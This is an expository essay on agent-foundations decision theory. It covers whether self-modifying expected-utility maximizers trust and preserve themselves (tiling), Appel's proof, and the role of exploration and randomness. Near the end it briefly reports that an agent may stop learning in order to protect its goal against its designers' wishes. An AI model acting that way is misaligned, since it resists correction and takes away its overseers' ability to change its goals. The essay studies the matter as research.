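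Its opinion at step 108 would therefore be about a different history, so the agent can't use that opinion at step 100 to judge the plan it was considering, and the last move of the induction fails. The agent can trust itself only for about as many steps as its explicit memory covers, however large c is. Under Expected Future Expectations, an agent should already agree with what it expects to think later, but this doesn't help it make a decision if its later self has predictably lost the information that the decision depends on.

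It is also unclear what "my past actions" refers to after an agent rewrites itself. If the phrase means "the outputs of this source code", a program that replaces itself may end up with preferences about a history that is no longer the actual one. Defining the past by the chain of successive programs solves this, because the nth action is then whatever the nth program chose.

### Why the number of steps can't grow

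The theorem holds for any number of steps ahead, whether ten or a million, as long as that number stays fixed while t increases. Letting it grow, so that at step t the agent trusts itself for t or t² more steps, would require the assumption about altered pasts to hold for longer and longer pasts. The agent only has to handle the altered pasts that an efficient rival could produce, so the number of equalities can grow polynomially rather than exponentially. But each equality takes time to become approximately true, and there is no guarantee that they all do so at the same rate. Suppose that one new equality is added at each step, and that the nth takes 2ⁿ steps to become approximately true. Then the agent has only nine of the 1,000 equalities it needs at step 1,000, and only 19 of the million it needs at step 1,000,000.

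A parable illustrates the same point. A swimmer on a beach looks at a distant island that keeps receding. Reaching it would be better than staying where she is, and she is confident that anyone who just kept swimming would get there. She stays on the beach anyway because, as far as she can tell, there is some small chance at each point along the way that she will stop swimming, for no reason she can now name, and drown. "Keep swimming" is a simple rule, so it can serve as B, but she can't establish that her own choices would do as well as the rule over the whole distance.

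If she is 99% sure of herself at each of 100 stages, and the stages are independent, her confidence in finishing is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. Over 1,000 stages it is about 0.00004. If reaching the island is worth 1, staying on the beach 0.5 and drowning 0, she should set out only if the island is at most 68 stages away.

Learning helps her only if the distance doesn't grow as fast as her confidence. Suppose her doubt at each stage is 1/t after t steps of experience. After 100 steps her doubt is 1%, and a 100-stage swim succeeds with probability 0.37. After 10,000 steps her doubt is 0.01%, and the same swim succeeds with probability 0.99. But if the island is by then 10,000 stages away, the probability is 0.37 again, and if its distance grows as t², the probability goes to zero. In the theorem the errors are small differences in expected utility, which add up instead of multiplying, but the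 outcome is similar. The sum of k errors of size 1/t is k/t, which goes to zero if k is fixed but not if k grows as fast as t.

If the agent learned faster, it could trust itself further ahead. For example, if its doubt fell as 1/t³, it could safely trust itself even t² steps ahead. But the theorems about logical inductors don't guarantee any such rate, and the agent would need the same rate for all the altered pasts at once.

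*Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)* avoids the receding island by comparing candidates for a single handover. This doesn't require a series of k inequalities, so errors don't accumulate. The paper models self-modification as a chain of programs, which also settles which past the agent is referring to after it rewrites itself. Each candidate is a program, and the agent can estimate its later actions without listing them. But the approach requires the agent's expectations about programs to meet several conditions, and a logical inductor meets only some of them, and only in the limit.

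## The tiling argument for an agent that never acts at random

An agent that prefers its own choice of buttons to another program's might still want to turn itself into that program. Abram Demski (2018) makes this point in *A Rationality Condition for CDT Is That It Equal EDT (Part 2)* about the theorem on trust over k steps, which compares sequences of actions and does not cover self-modification. Alex Appel's *Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)* deals with self-modification directly, using the model in which each program outputs an action and a successor. Demski calls the result "very preliminary", and Appel warned that the proof might have serious problems.

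Suppose an expected-utility maximizer never explores and breaks ties in favour of a successor that is also an expected-utility maximizer. Suppose also that four assumptions hold exactly at every step. The claim is that the agent then always chooses such a successor, and that successor does the same, so every program in the chain is an expected-utility maximizer with the original utility function.

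### What the agent does before it chooses

The following notation adapts Appel's:

- h is the sequence of past actions.
- M is the maximizer now in charge, and E[…] stands for its expectations.
- M′ is the maximizer that could take charge at the next step, and E′[…] stands for its expectations.
- R is a rival to M′ on M's menu of successors.
- U(h, x, π) is the utility of the sequence that consists of h, then the action x, then all the actions of the chain that starts with program π. U(h, π) is the same thing with π's chain starting directly after h.

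M outputs the pair (x, π) with the highest value of

E[U(h, x, π) | M takes x].

The condition includes only the action, not the choice of successor. Conditional expectations are less reliable when the condition is improbable, and "I press green" is more probable than "I press green and hand over to this particular program".

M′ uses M's rule and utility function, but it isn't an exact copy of M, because its beliefs are one step newer and its menu may be longer. Before it scores any pairs, it does three things. It finds out which action M took. It runs every rival on M's menu, notes the action and successor each one outputs, and adds those successors to its own menu. Finally, it works through a proof like the one below, so that its expectations take the result into account.

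### "Whatever I do" and "press green"

M doesn't know what M′ will do. It can only think of M′'s action as "whatever M′ does", while M′ compares particular actions such as pressing green. The *agreement* assumption connects the two descriptions. Let h′ be the past as M′ sees it, which is h followed by x, and let y be the action that M′ in fact takes. Then

E′[U(h′, M′)] = E′[U(h′, y, the successor M′ chooses) | M′ takes y].

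In words, if M′ is going to press green, its estimate for "I do whatever I do" equals its estimate for "I press green".

The theorem on trust over k steps needed a similar equality, and a causal agent can violate it. In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails, and one wins if the choices match while the other wins if they differ. Suppose the agent's opponent is a predictor who always knows the agent's choice and plays to beat it, so the agent gets 0 in every round. After each round, a causal agent calculates that the other choice would have earned 1 against the side its opponent actually played. It therefore learns to choose whichever side it least expects itself to choose. Its choices come to look random, and its estimate for each side settles at 1/2. But its estimate for "I choose a side" is 0, because it has received 0 every time.

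Demski adds an option not to play, which pays a sure 1/4. The causal agent turns this down because it wrongly expects 1/2 from playing. (Demski's text names the evidential agent here, but given his numbers, he must mean the causal one.) An evidential agent expects 0 from either heads or tails, so it takes the 1/4.

The tiling argument fails with the same numbers. Suppose one round remains and M can hand over to M′, a causal agent, or to R, a program that never plays. M′ will score heads at 1/2 and staying out at 1/4, so it will play and, by its own estimates, do better than R. But M, which knows M′ only as "whatever M′ does", expects 0 from M′ and 1/4 from R. It therefore hands over to R, and the chain no longer consists of maximizers.

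Appel's agent gets this case right because it is evidential. A commenter added that an ordinary Bayesian agent that learns from rewards comes to believe that its choice causes the predictor's reply, so it also gets the case right unless its initial beliefs deter it from experimenting. Appel thinks a logical inductor probably meets the agreement assumption in the limit, because traders could profit from any lasting gap between the two prices.

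Demski describes two ways for an agent to satisfy the assumption. The first is to learn to predict its own action, so that it already takes "whatever I do" to mean "press green". This isn't always possible. For example, someone might offer the agent $100 minus an amount that grows with how strongly it expected the action it takes, so it would lose money by being predictable. The second is for the agent's causal estimate for each action it might take to equal its evidential estimate. Demski prefers to treat this as a requirement on the agent. One can call the predictor's game unfair and excuse the agent's poor results, since an opponent who sees the coin first will beat everyone, but an agent that keeps expecting 1/2 has a false belief about what would have happened.

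### An environment with a grudge

*Fairness* means here that learning which action M′ takes is not bad news about that action. If R's next action is r and the successor it chooses is R₂, the assumption is that

E′[U(h′, r, R₂)] = E′[U(h′, r, R₂) | M′ takes r].

A box could contain a copy of M′'s code. At the next step, the box runs the code and gives a reward of 1 if the button pressed differs from the one the code outputs. It runs M′'s code even if another program is choosing the button by then. If M′ takes over, it always gets 0. Another program, R, always presses green. If M assigns equal probability to M′'s code outputting green and outputting red, then M expects 1/2 from R and 0 from M′, so it hands over to R.

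M′ can't avoid the loss by pressing green as R would, because the code in the box then also outputs green, and pressing green earns nothing. The value of pressing green is 1/2 before M′ learns what it will do and 0 once it learns that it will press green. An environment like this gives a maximizer a reason to become something other than a maximizer. The predictor that sees the actual coin gives the agent no reason to change how it chooses, because it beats every program that plays.

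A commenter objected that fairness didn't need to be an assumption, because Appel had already defined utility as a function of the action sequence, so two programs that take the same actions must get the same utility. Appel replied with a case like the box. The payment depends only on which buttons are pressed and on a fixed calculation inside the environment, so utility is still a function of the actions. But the agent is uncertain about the result of that calculation, and its own action is evidence about it. The commenter accepted this and restated fairness as the assumption that the agent's uncertainty about the utility of each action sequence is uncorrelated with certain facts about what programs output. Fairness therefore restricts the agent's beliefs as well as the environment.

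### Copying the rival's move

Suppose the environment rewards the agent for performing the hamster dance. This environment is fair, since the reward doesn't depend on which program performs the dance or why. The agent isn't certain that it remembers the steps, but a second program on the menu is sure to perform them correctly. If the agent is 90% sure that the next step is "left arm", and the reward depends on that step alone, "move the left arm" has an expected utility of 0.9, while "let the dance program make its move" has an expected utility of 1. The agent does better by becoming the dance program, even though the program will only move an arm that the agent could have moved itself.

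If the agent could run the dance program and see that its next move is "left arm", both options would be worth 1. It could then make the move and remain a maximizer. Appel calls this strategy-stealing. The *copying* assumption is that, by the next step, M′ has computed the action r that R would take and has R's chosen successor R₂ among its own options. M′ can then choose the pair (r, R₂), and from then on everything happens as it would have under R. M′ doesn't need to compute R's whole future, because R₂ takes over after this step.

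This makes the result broader than the theorem about k steps, in which the agent had to know a rival's presses in advance. Here R can react to a complicated environment or depend on prices that the agent doesn't have yet, as long as M′ can find out R's next move in time. But the assumption still excludes a successor that is much faster than the agent. If R can finish the long computation that decides which button pays, and M′ can't, then R is a dance program whose next step M′ doesn't know. M may then hand over to R, which may be an excellent choice by M's own utility function, but the theorem no longer guarantees that R is an expected-utility maximizer or will choose one as its successor.

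The menu also has to be small enough to search. A commenter pointed out that a search through all programs would never end, and that action sequences are easier to search because, if utility is continuous, a finite initial stretch of actions determines it to any desired accuracy. Appel answered that the agent searches only a limited set of programs that are sure to halt in reasonable time, and that it can add more later. The commenter replied that every program in such a set might be far from optimal. That is correct, but the theorem only compares M′ with the alternatives on the menu, so a maximizer with a poor menu can still tile even if it performs badly.

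### Deferring to later beliefs

Because M compares M′ with R before M′ has done its calculations, it needs a reason to adopt the conclusion that M′ will reach. The *future-trust* assumption supplies one:

E[E′[X] | M takes x] = E[X | M takes x],

where X is one of the utilities in question. Supposing that M takes x, its present estimate of X equals the estimate that it expects M′ to have.

Appel describes equations of this form as "emphatically false in general". They can fail because of the condition. Suppose the condition is "the coin landed heads" instead of "M takes x", and X is worth 1 if the coin landed heads and 0 otherwise. Given heads, X is worth 1, so the right side is 1. If the agent will have seen the coin by the next step, its later estimate given heads is also 1, and the two sides are equal. If the coin stays covered, the later estimate is 1/2 however the coin landed, so the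 left side is 1/2. The equation therefore needs a condition that the later agent will know to be true if it is true. "M takes x" qualifies because M′ begins by finding out what M did.

The assumption would probably also fail if M′ had forgotten something that M knew. It is stronger than *Expected Future Expectations*, which rules out only a change that the agent expects on average. An agent can satisfy that theorem and still distrust itself, as *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) notes. For example, an agent might give a sentence probability 1/2 today and be convinced that tomorrow it will give the sentence probability 0 if the sentence is true and 1 if it is false. Tomorrow's probability averages 1/2, so the agent expects no net change, but it would be foolish to act on that probability.

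### The contradiction

Suppose that M finds some pair (x, R) strictly better than every pair that has M′ as the successor. In particular,

E[U(h, x, R) | M takes x] > E[U(h, x, M′) | M takes x].

Suppose M takes x. At the next step, M′ has run R and knows that R outputs (r, R₂). Let (y, S) be the pair that M′ chooses.

1. M′ chooses the best pair on its menu, and (r, R₂) is on it. So E′[U(h′, y, S) | M′ takes y] ≥ E′[U(h′, r, R₂) | M′ takes r].
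2. By agreement, the left side equals E′[U(h′, M′)], the value of letting M′ do whatever it does.
3. By fairness, the right side equals E′[U(h′, r, R₂)]. The condition "M′ takes r" drops out.
4. Since M′ has computed that R outputs (r, R₂), this equals E′[U(h′, R)], the value of letting R do whatever it does.
5. Therefore E′[U(h′, M′)] ≥ E′[U(h′, R)]. M′ will consider itself at least as good a successor as R.
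6. M can go through steps 1 to 5 before it chooses, on the supposition that it takes x. So E[E′[U(h′, M′)] | M takes x] ≥ E[E′[U(h′, R)] | M takes x].
7. By future-trust, M can replace the later estimates with its own. Since h′ is h followed by x, this gives E[U(h, x, M′) | M takes x] ≥ E[U(h, x, R) | M takes x], which contradicts the starting point.

M never needs to know y, S, r or R₂. It reasons only that M′ will choose the best pair it can find and that R's pair will be among those M′ considers, so the argument satisfies the Vingean principle.

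The sixth step requires that if M has proved "if I take x, then this quantity is at least c", its expectation of the quantity given x is at least c. Appel also assumes that conditional expectations add and subtract in the usual way. The agreement assumption covers only M′'s action, but the second step also replaces the particular successor S with "whatever successor M′ chooses". Appel justifies this replacement by a reasonable analogy, but strictly speaking it is an extra assumption.

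The argument shows only that M′ is at least as good as R. If they are equal, M could choose either, so the agent has to break ties in favour of M′. With that rule, M hands over to M′. The same argument then applies to M′ and its successor, and so on along the chain. Each maximizer calculates expected utility as if all earlier programs had been maximizers, and the result confirms this assumption.

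### The two-button agent

Let green be worth 1/2 at step 1. From step 2 onward, the outcome of a computation decides which button pays 1/2ⁿ at step n. M is about to press green at step 1 and wants to choose a successor. R is a program that M expects to earn 80% of what remains, so pressing green and handing over to R is worth

0.5 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.9.

M does not know which buttons M′ would press. If M treated M′ as no better than a coin toss, it would value M′ at 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. On these figures, M should hand over to R.

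But by step 2, M′ will have run R. Suppose it finds that R presses red and then hands over to R₂. M′ can do the same, so it will expect at least as much from its own choice as from R. M expects the later estimate of R to average 0.9, so it must expect the later estimate of M′ to average at least 0.9. By future-trust, M's present estimate of M′ must then also be at least 0.9, so an estimate of 0.75 is inconsistent with the assumptions.

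M′ may well be worth more than R. Suppose M thinks that M′ is equally likely to estimate R's value at 0.98 or 0.82, and that in the second case M′ will know of a different pair worth 0.88.

| What M′ discovers at step 2 | Value of R | Value of M′ |
|---|---|---|
| R is very good | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| R is mediocre | 0.82 | 0.88 |
| Average, as M sees it | 0.90 | 0.93 |

A maximizer can follow R when R is good and depart from it otherwise, whereas R always follows R. Appel regards this as an advantage of looking only one step ahead. An agent can follow a long sequence of actions it likes one move at a time and still change course if it later finds something better.

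If M′ copied R completely, it would hand over to R₂ at step 2, and R₂ may not be a maximizer. But the same argument applies to that decision, so M′'s own maximizing successor is at least as good as R₂. M′ therefore presses red, as R would have done, and hands over to a maximizer.

In the original example, where green always pays, the green-presser ties with M′, and only the tie-breaking rule keeps the agent from turning itself into a green-presser.

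### The undecidable sentence

Most of the argument in the comments was about future-trust. Appel had written that the equation becomes plausible when the later beliefs assign the condition φ probability 1 exactly when φ is true, and that he wasn't certain whether logical inductors have the property he needed in the limit. A commenter replied that they don't. If φ is true but undecidable (the axioms neither prove nor refute it), as with the consistency of Peano arithmetic, a logical inductor never becomes certain of it.

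The commenter suggested a weaker equation in which the condition moves inside the later expectation:

E[E′[X | φ]] = E[X | φ].

This one holds for the covered coin, because the agent's estimate of X given heads is 1 today and will be 1 tomorrow, whether or not anyone uncovers the coin.

Appel gave two answers. First, he hadn't claimed future-trust for all true sentences. In the proof, φ is always "M takes x", a fact about a program's output that M′ will have settled. Second, the weaker equation doesn't fit the proof. M supposes that it takes x and then predicts what M′ will believe after seeing x happen, so the condition has to stay outside the later expectation. The weaker equation describes what M′ would think on a supposition, but M′ doesn't use that supposition to choose its action.

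The commenter then noted that φ must be settled by the very next step, not just eventually, and Appel agreed. Prompt answers also matter for logical inductors. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor's errors on a sequence of questions average out to zero if it can learn the answer to each question before it has to answer the next. Without such feedback, its probabilities may be guesswork. They give the example of statements in ever larger clusters, where the statements in each cluster are all true or all false, depending on a digit of π that is too hard to compute. A reasoner that sensibly gives each statement 50% can then be wrong in the same direction a billion times in a row.

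M's action is not undecidable, so the undecidable sentence is not a counterexample to the proof. But later in the exchange Appel wrote that he had become less confident that conditional future-trust holds for all conditionals, and that he would try to work out where it fails. The equation follows from the rules of probability for an ideal Bayesian reasoner that is certain to learn whether φ is true, because today's estimate given φ is the average of the estimates it might have after learning φ. The doubt therefore concerns reasoners with limited computing power, for which the equation is at best approximate and the errors grow when the condition is improbable.

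### Exact equalities

Appel found the proof unsatisfactory, mainly because it relies on exact equalities, whereas a logical inductor's equalities hold only in the limit. The argument uses about six equalities: agreement for the action and for the successor, fairness, the replacement of (r, R₂) by R, and future-trust once on each side. If each can be off by 0.001, the argument rules out only rivals that appear to lead by more than 0.006.

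Small errors matter most when options are tied. The green-presser and M′ are both worth 1, but if M estimates them at 1 and 0.999, as it might, the tie-breaking rule doesn't apply and M becomes a green-presser. An agent could protect itself by switching only when a rival leads by more than the combined error in the two estimates. To set that margin, it would need to know how large its errors are at a given step, and the theorems about logical inductors don't provide this.

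The agent also has the limitations of evidential decision theory. Appel was unsure what it would do in Parfit's hitchhiker, a problem in which a driver rescues a stranded traveller only if he predicts that she will pay him once they reach town. When she has to decide, she is already safe and gains nothing by paying. Yet her later action affects whether the rescue took place, and the proof cannot account for such effects. The updateless agents that Demski and colleagues study are a response to such problems.

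Evidential reasoning also brings back the 0/0 problem. The first line of the proof uses the value of r given that M′ takes r, which is undefined if M′ is certain that it won't take r. Exploration would fix this, but the same line assumes that M′ always chooses the best pair on its menu, and an agent that explores sometimes doesn't.

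## How a random action breaks the argument

The tiling proof begins with this line:

E′[U(h′, y, S) | M′ takes y] ≥ E′[U(h′, r, R₂) | M′ takes r].

Here (y, S) is the pair that M′, the maximizer next in charge, outputs, and (r, R₂) is the pair that a rival program R would output in its place. The inequality holds because R's pair is one of the options available to M′, and M′ outputs the best option. If M′ explores, y may be a button it drew at random, and then R's pair can easily be better. *Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)* notes beside the inequality that it can fail with exploration steps. M′ can then no longer conclude that it is at least as good a successor as R, so M, the program now in charge, cannot adopt that conclusion. This happens even if all four of the proof's assumptions hold.

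Only the successor's exploration breaks the argument. The proof compares successors given the action x that M took, so it doesn't matter whether M took x at random, as long as M still chooses the best successor it can. Let M₀ be a maximizer that has M's utility function and never explores. If M₀ meets the four assumptions, the proof works with M₀ in place of M′, so M₀ is at least as good as any other successor on the menu, including one that explores.

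### One press in ten

Suppose that pressing green gives a reward of 1, pressing red gives 0, and ten steps remain. (Dividing the total by ten would keep utility between 0 and 1 without changing any comparison.) M′ explores on one step in ten, choosing the button by a coin toss, so it presses red one time in twenty. If every later program explores too, M′ averages 0.95 per step, or 9.5 in total. M₀ gets 10, so M hands over to M₀.

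When M′ draws red, it can get at most 9 from that point, whereas copying M₀'s green press would have given it 10. The first line of the proof fails in this case and holds in the other nineteen cases out of twenty. But M has to choose before the draw, so it must take this case into account.

M might keep exploration for one more step and let M′ hand over to M₀ afterwards. This would lower expected utility by only 0.05, from 10 to 9.95, but a maximizer avoids even a small loss, so it drops exploration at the first handover.

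### A trial worth making

Exploration was useless in that example because the agent already knew the reward from each button. Suppose instead that ten steps remain and that button A gives a reward of 1 per step. Button B either gives 3 every time, with probability 0.2, or gives nothing every time, and pressing it once shows which.

B pays 0.6 on average at the next step, so an agent that looks only one step ahead always presses A and earns 10 in total. Suppose this agent instead presses B with probability 0.1 at each step until it has tried B once, and from then on presses the better button. If it first tries B at step k, it has earned k − 1 from A. If B is good, the agent earns 3 at each of the remaining 11 − k steps. If B is bad, it earns nothing at step k and 1 at each of the 10 − k steps after that. Its expected total is 13.6 − 0.4k.

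| First press of B | Probability under the random rule | Expected total |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 0.100 | 13.2 |
| Step 2 | 0.090 | 12.8 |
| Step 5 | 0.066 | 11.6 |
| Step 10 | 0.039 | 9.6 |
| Never | 0.349 | 10.0 |

Averaged over the eleven possibilities, the random rule is worth about 11.1. This is better than always pressing A but worse than deliberately pressing B at step 1, which is worth 13.2. Under the random rule, the agent often presses B late, and about a third of the time it never presses B.

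M₀ makes the deliberate trial because a maximizer scores whole sequences of actions, not just the next payment. It presses B because that is the best option by its own beliefs, so the trial is not an exploration step. With n steps left, trying B is worth 1.4n − 0.8 and always pressing A is worth n, so the trial is the better choice if more than two steps remain. *Why Be Random?* (Icard 2019) describes the same trade-off for someone choosing dishes at a restaurant. On her last visit she should order whatever she expects to like best, but if she will return many times, it may be worth risking one bad meal on something new. If she has probabilities for how every sequence of orders would turn out, she can plan her experiments and doesn't need to randomize them.

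So information can be worth a sacrifice, but M would still replace the random explorer with a planner if one were available. If M could choose only between the random rule and a program that always presses A, it would choose the random rule, which has an expected value of 11.1 rather than 10. Icard considers this a legitimate reason to randomize, because an agent with no time left to think should take the best option it has found, even if that option involves chance. He quotes the physicist E. T. Jaynes, who held that a nonrandomized method can always do better "but requires more thinking".

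The planner's choices are also only as good as its beliefs. If it gives B a 4% chance of being good, it values the trial at 0.04 × 30 + 0.96 × 9 = 9.84, so it presses A for all ten steps, even if B would have given a reward of 3 every time. Such mistakes are one reason an agent needs to explore.

### Why a random policy is never strictly best

Suppose a random program makes all its coin tosses before it starts and writes down the results. From then on it is a deterministic program that follows the list. Its value before the tosses is therefore an average of the values of deterministic programs, weighted by the probabilities of the lists. An average can't be larger than every number that goes into it, so at least one of the deterministic programs is worth at least as much as the random one. In the button B example, the average is 11.1 and the best entry in the table is 13.2.

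Icard presents this as the standard Bayesian argument against randomizing. A random choice is permissible if the options it mixes are tied for best, but access to a coin never raises the best expected utility an agent can get. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, a thesis on agents that learn by trial and error, has the same result for agents that act step by step. After any history h, the value V of a policy π is a weighted average over its actions a:

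V(h) = Σ π(a | h) × V(h, a).

An optimal policy therefore gives positive probability only to actions tied for the highest value. A deterministic optimal policy always exists in his setting, where rewards are bounded, the agent has finitely many possible actions and observations at each step, and the weights on future rewards have a finite sum.

Thus in an environment that responds only to actions, an explorer is never better than the best deterministic program, and it is worse whenever some of its random presses lower its expected utility. The argument requires that the environment not respond to the agent's action probabilities and that the agent be able to follow any of the lists.

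### A predictor that can't foresee the toss

Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, study environments that respond to an agent's policy as well as its actions. In one of their examples, Death in Damascus, the agent can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo. Death will go to one of the two cities, and the agent survives only if it is in the other. Death knows the agent's probabilities but can't foresee the random draw, so if the agent stays with probability p, Death goes to Damascus with probability p. Survival is worth 10, and the agent's expected utility is

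p × 10(1 − p) + (1 − p) × 10p = 20p(1 − p).

Both deterministic policies are worth 0, and deciding by a fair coin toss is worth 5. The averaging argument fails because a list of tosses fixed in advance would be a different policy, and Death would respond to it differently. An agent that means to stay, but explores one step in ten by tossing a coin, stays with probability 0.95, and its policy is worth 0.95. It has reason to keep exploring if the only alternative is never to explore, but it would rather become a program that always tosses a coin. If Death could foresee the toss, every policy would be worth 0.

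A predictor does not always make randomness useful. In the paper's version of Newcomb's problem, an opaque box contains 10 with a probability equal to the agent's probability of taking only that box, and a second box always contains 5. An agent that takes only the opaque box with probability q, and both boxes otherwise, has an expected payoff of 5 + 5q. This is highest at q = 1, so exploration again lowers the agent's expected payoff.

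Neither environment is fair, so the tiling theorem didn't cover them in the first place.

### An agent that can't tell where it is

The absent-minded driver passes two junctions that look identical to him, and he can't remember whether he has already passed one. *From Natural Language to Extensive-Form Game Representations* (2025) gives the usual payoffs: 0 for leaving at the first junction, 4 for leaving at the second and 1 for driving on past both. If he continues with probability c at each junction, he expects

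4c(1 − c) + c² = 4c − 3c².

Always leaving is worth 0 and always continuing is worth 1. Continuing with probability 2/3 is worth 4/3, which is better than either. The best list of actions would be "continue, then leave", worth 4, but he can't follow it because he doesn't know which junction he has reached. Even ordinary exploration helps him. If he means to continue but lets a coin toss decide one time in ten, he continues with probability 0.95 and expects about 1.09.

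*The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which the random actions are experiments. A company installs the same recommendation program on many phones, which can't communicate during the day. A deterministic program would show every user the same content, which would yield very little information, so the company does better if each copy chooses at random.

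Forgetting doesn't always make randomness useful, however. *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* (Berker, Tewolde and colleagues, 2024) uses the term *absentmindedness* for cases in which a player can face the same decision more than once along a single path and can't tell the occasions apart. Without absentmindedness, each decision comes up at most once along a path. Expected utility is then linear in the probabilities of each choice when the others stay fixed, so a player can make the choices deterministic one at a time without lowering expected utility. The agents in the tiling proof have the full sequence of past actions, so, unlike the driver, they can tell such occasions apart.

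### What the agent gives up

M₀ keeps the utility function and decision rule and lacks only the random presses, like the non-explorer in the earlier table of four successors. In the LessWrong entry *reflective stability*, an agent is reflectively stable *in some regard* if it will build only successors that think similarly in that regard. An exploring maximizer can therefore be reflectively stable in its utility function but not in its exploration.

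The entry's example of partial stability is an agent that accepts any plan with high enough expected utility. Such an agent will approve of a successor like itself, but it may also approve of a maximizer. The exploring maximizer is less stable, because it rejects an exploring successor whenever M₀ is available and exploration lowers expected utility.

Everitt and colleagues warn that a realistic agent may stop itself from learning, as well as from exploring. If its designers want its utility function to change as it learns, the agent will want to stop learning, because that protects its present goal against its designers' wishes.

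All of this holds only if the random draw covers the button and not the choice of successor.

### How much the agent gains by dropping exploration

One can repair the proof's first line by adding a correction. Suppose M′ outputs its best pair with probability 1 − ε. Otherwise it presses a random button and then chooses the best successor it can. Let V be the value of its best pair by its own estimates, and let c be the average loss when it explores. Before the draw, M′ is worth

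(1 − ε)V + ε(V − c) = V − εc.

V is still at least the value of copying R, so

E′[U(h′, M′)] ≥ E′[U(h′, R)] − εc.

The remaining steps of the proof carry the extra term along, and M concludes that

E[U(h, x, M′) | M takes x] ≥ E[U(h, x, R) | M takes x] − E[εc | M takes x].

M may still prefer R, but only by as much as it expects exploration to cost.

This bound covers one step of exploration, after which the chain can stop exploring. If every later program must explore too, the bound becomes the expected sum of ε_k × c_k over all later steps k, where c_k is the loss from a random press at step k compared with never exploring again. This is because a chain that explores for j steps and then stops differs in value from one that explores for j + 1 steps by the expected loss from one exploration step, and these differences add up to the total. Maximizers that allow for their own later random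 presses can lose less than this, but not more.

With the green and red buttons, a random press loses 0.5 on average, so the expected loss over ten steps is 10 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.5, which is the difference between 10 and 9.5. With A and B, a maximizer that tosses a coin one step in ten gets about 12.6 instead of 13.2. The random rule in the table loses more, about 2.1, but the bound doesn't apply to it because its usual choice, pressing A, isn't the best.

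Whether the loss tends to zero depends partly on how one measures it. If green is worth 1/2ⁿ at step n, one has to measure the loss as a share of the remaining utility, as in the theorem on trust over k steps. An agent with a constant exploration rate of 0.1 then loses 5% of the remaining utility, however long it has been running. If the rate falls to zero and each wrong press loses only that step's utility, the share lost also falls to zero.

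A random press may do lasting damage, though, and the loss then depends on how far ahead the agent's utility extends. Leike defines an *effective horizon* as the number of steps that contain all but a small share of the remaining weight, and shows that two policies which agree up to the horizon differ in value by at most that share. The share of utility lost to exploration is therefore at most the expected number of exploration steps before the horizon, plus the share of weight beyond it. If green on step n is worth 1/2ⁿ, ten steps contain all but 1/1,024 of what remains. An agent that explores with probability 1/t at step t takes, on average, about 0.01 exploration steps in the ten that follow step 1,000. Even if every random press ruined everything after it, the agent would lose at most about 1.1% of the remaining utility to exploration, and this bound tends to zero as the horizon contains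 fewer exploration steps.

The result is different if pressing green at step n is worth 1/(n(n + 1)). Half of the utility remaining at step t then comes after step 2t, and an agent that explores at rate 1/t expects about 0.69 exploration steps between t and 2t, however large t is. If pressing red ends all further utility, exploration always loses about a third of what remains. The rate has to fall faster than 1/t for this loss to vanish. A rate of 1/t², for example, is fast enough.

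Even if the expected utility lost to exploration shrinks toward zero, exploration doesn't tile in the strict sense, because a maximizer will switch to M₀ for any gain, however small. An agent that switches only when an alternative's expected utility is higher by some fixed margin would keep exploring once the loss fell below that margin. Both agents calculate the loss from their current beliefs, and if those beliefs are wrong about an action the agent never takes, the calculation won't show what it could have learned by exploring.

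## Why the agent needs random actions, and how many

An agent that stops exploring has to rely on what it already believes about the actions it no longer takes. A forum post, *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, mentions the simplest case, the 5-and-10 problem. One option gives a utility of 5 and another gives 10. An agent that thinks the second would give −10 takes the 5 every time. It always gets the 5 it predicted, so it never discovers its mistake.

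Evidential agents also face the 0/0 problem, and their estimates are unreliable for any action they rarely take. Exploration helps only while the agent can't tell whether it is exploring. In *An environment for studying counterfactuals*, another forum post, the agent can stay uncertain about this, and so condition on any of its actions, only by ignoring some of the information it has. If it updates on that information, it can infer whether it is exploring, and some of its actions have probability zero again.

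### The cosmic ray

Suppose an agent can take either $100 or $1. Very occasionally, a cosmic ray hits its circuits and makes it take the sum it didn't choose, and it then has to pay $1,000 for a check-up. The agent is convinced that it will choose the $1. It therefore expects to take the $100 only if a ray hits it, which has probability p, or if an exploration step makes it do so, which has probability ε. Given that it takes the $100, its expected payoff is

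100 − 1,000 × p/(p + ε).

If p is one in a million and ε is one in a billion, this is about −$899. The agent chooses the $1, just as it predicted. More experience would not change its choice, because its statistics are accurate. It did need a check-up in 999 of every 1,000 cases where it took the $100. Its mistake is to treat taking the $100 as a symptom of a cosmic-ray hit. Taking the $100 doesn't cause such hits, but an agent that never chooses it deliberately takes it almost only when it has been hit.

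Frequent enough exploration breaks the association. With these payoffs, the $100 looks better than the $1 once ε is more than about nine times p. If ε is one in 100,000, the estimated value of taking the $100 rises to about $9, and the agent switches. After that it expects to take the $100, and taking the $1 becomes the sign of a ray. Without exploration, either expectation can sustain itself, so the agent's starting beliefs determine which one it ends up with. *Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)* gives such self-fulfilling prophecies as a reason to keep exploration steps, even though its proof fails when those steps are present.

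### Planning well with bad beliefs

A planner can experiment when it thinks doing so is worthwhile, but under some beliefs no experiment is. Suppose button A gives 1 per step. The agent thinks there is a 1% chance that button B gives 3 per step and a 99% chance that pressing B even once ends all reward forever. With n steps left, B is worth 0.03n and A is worth n. Trying B is therefore never worthwhile, however large n is, and pressing A gives the agent no evidence about B.

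Leike proves that this can happen to AIXI, an idealized Bayesian agent that assigns positive probability to every computable environment. AIXI never rules out its true environment if that environment is computable, but an unlucky or adversarial choice of initial probabilities can still make it misbehave drastically. Leike also shows that *Pareto optimality*, a common standard of good performance, doesn't detect the problem. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in some. In the class of all computable environments, every policy is Pareto optimal, including one that presses A forever.

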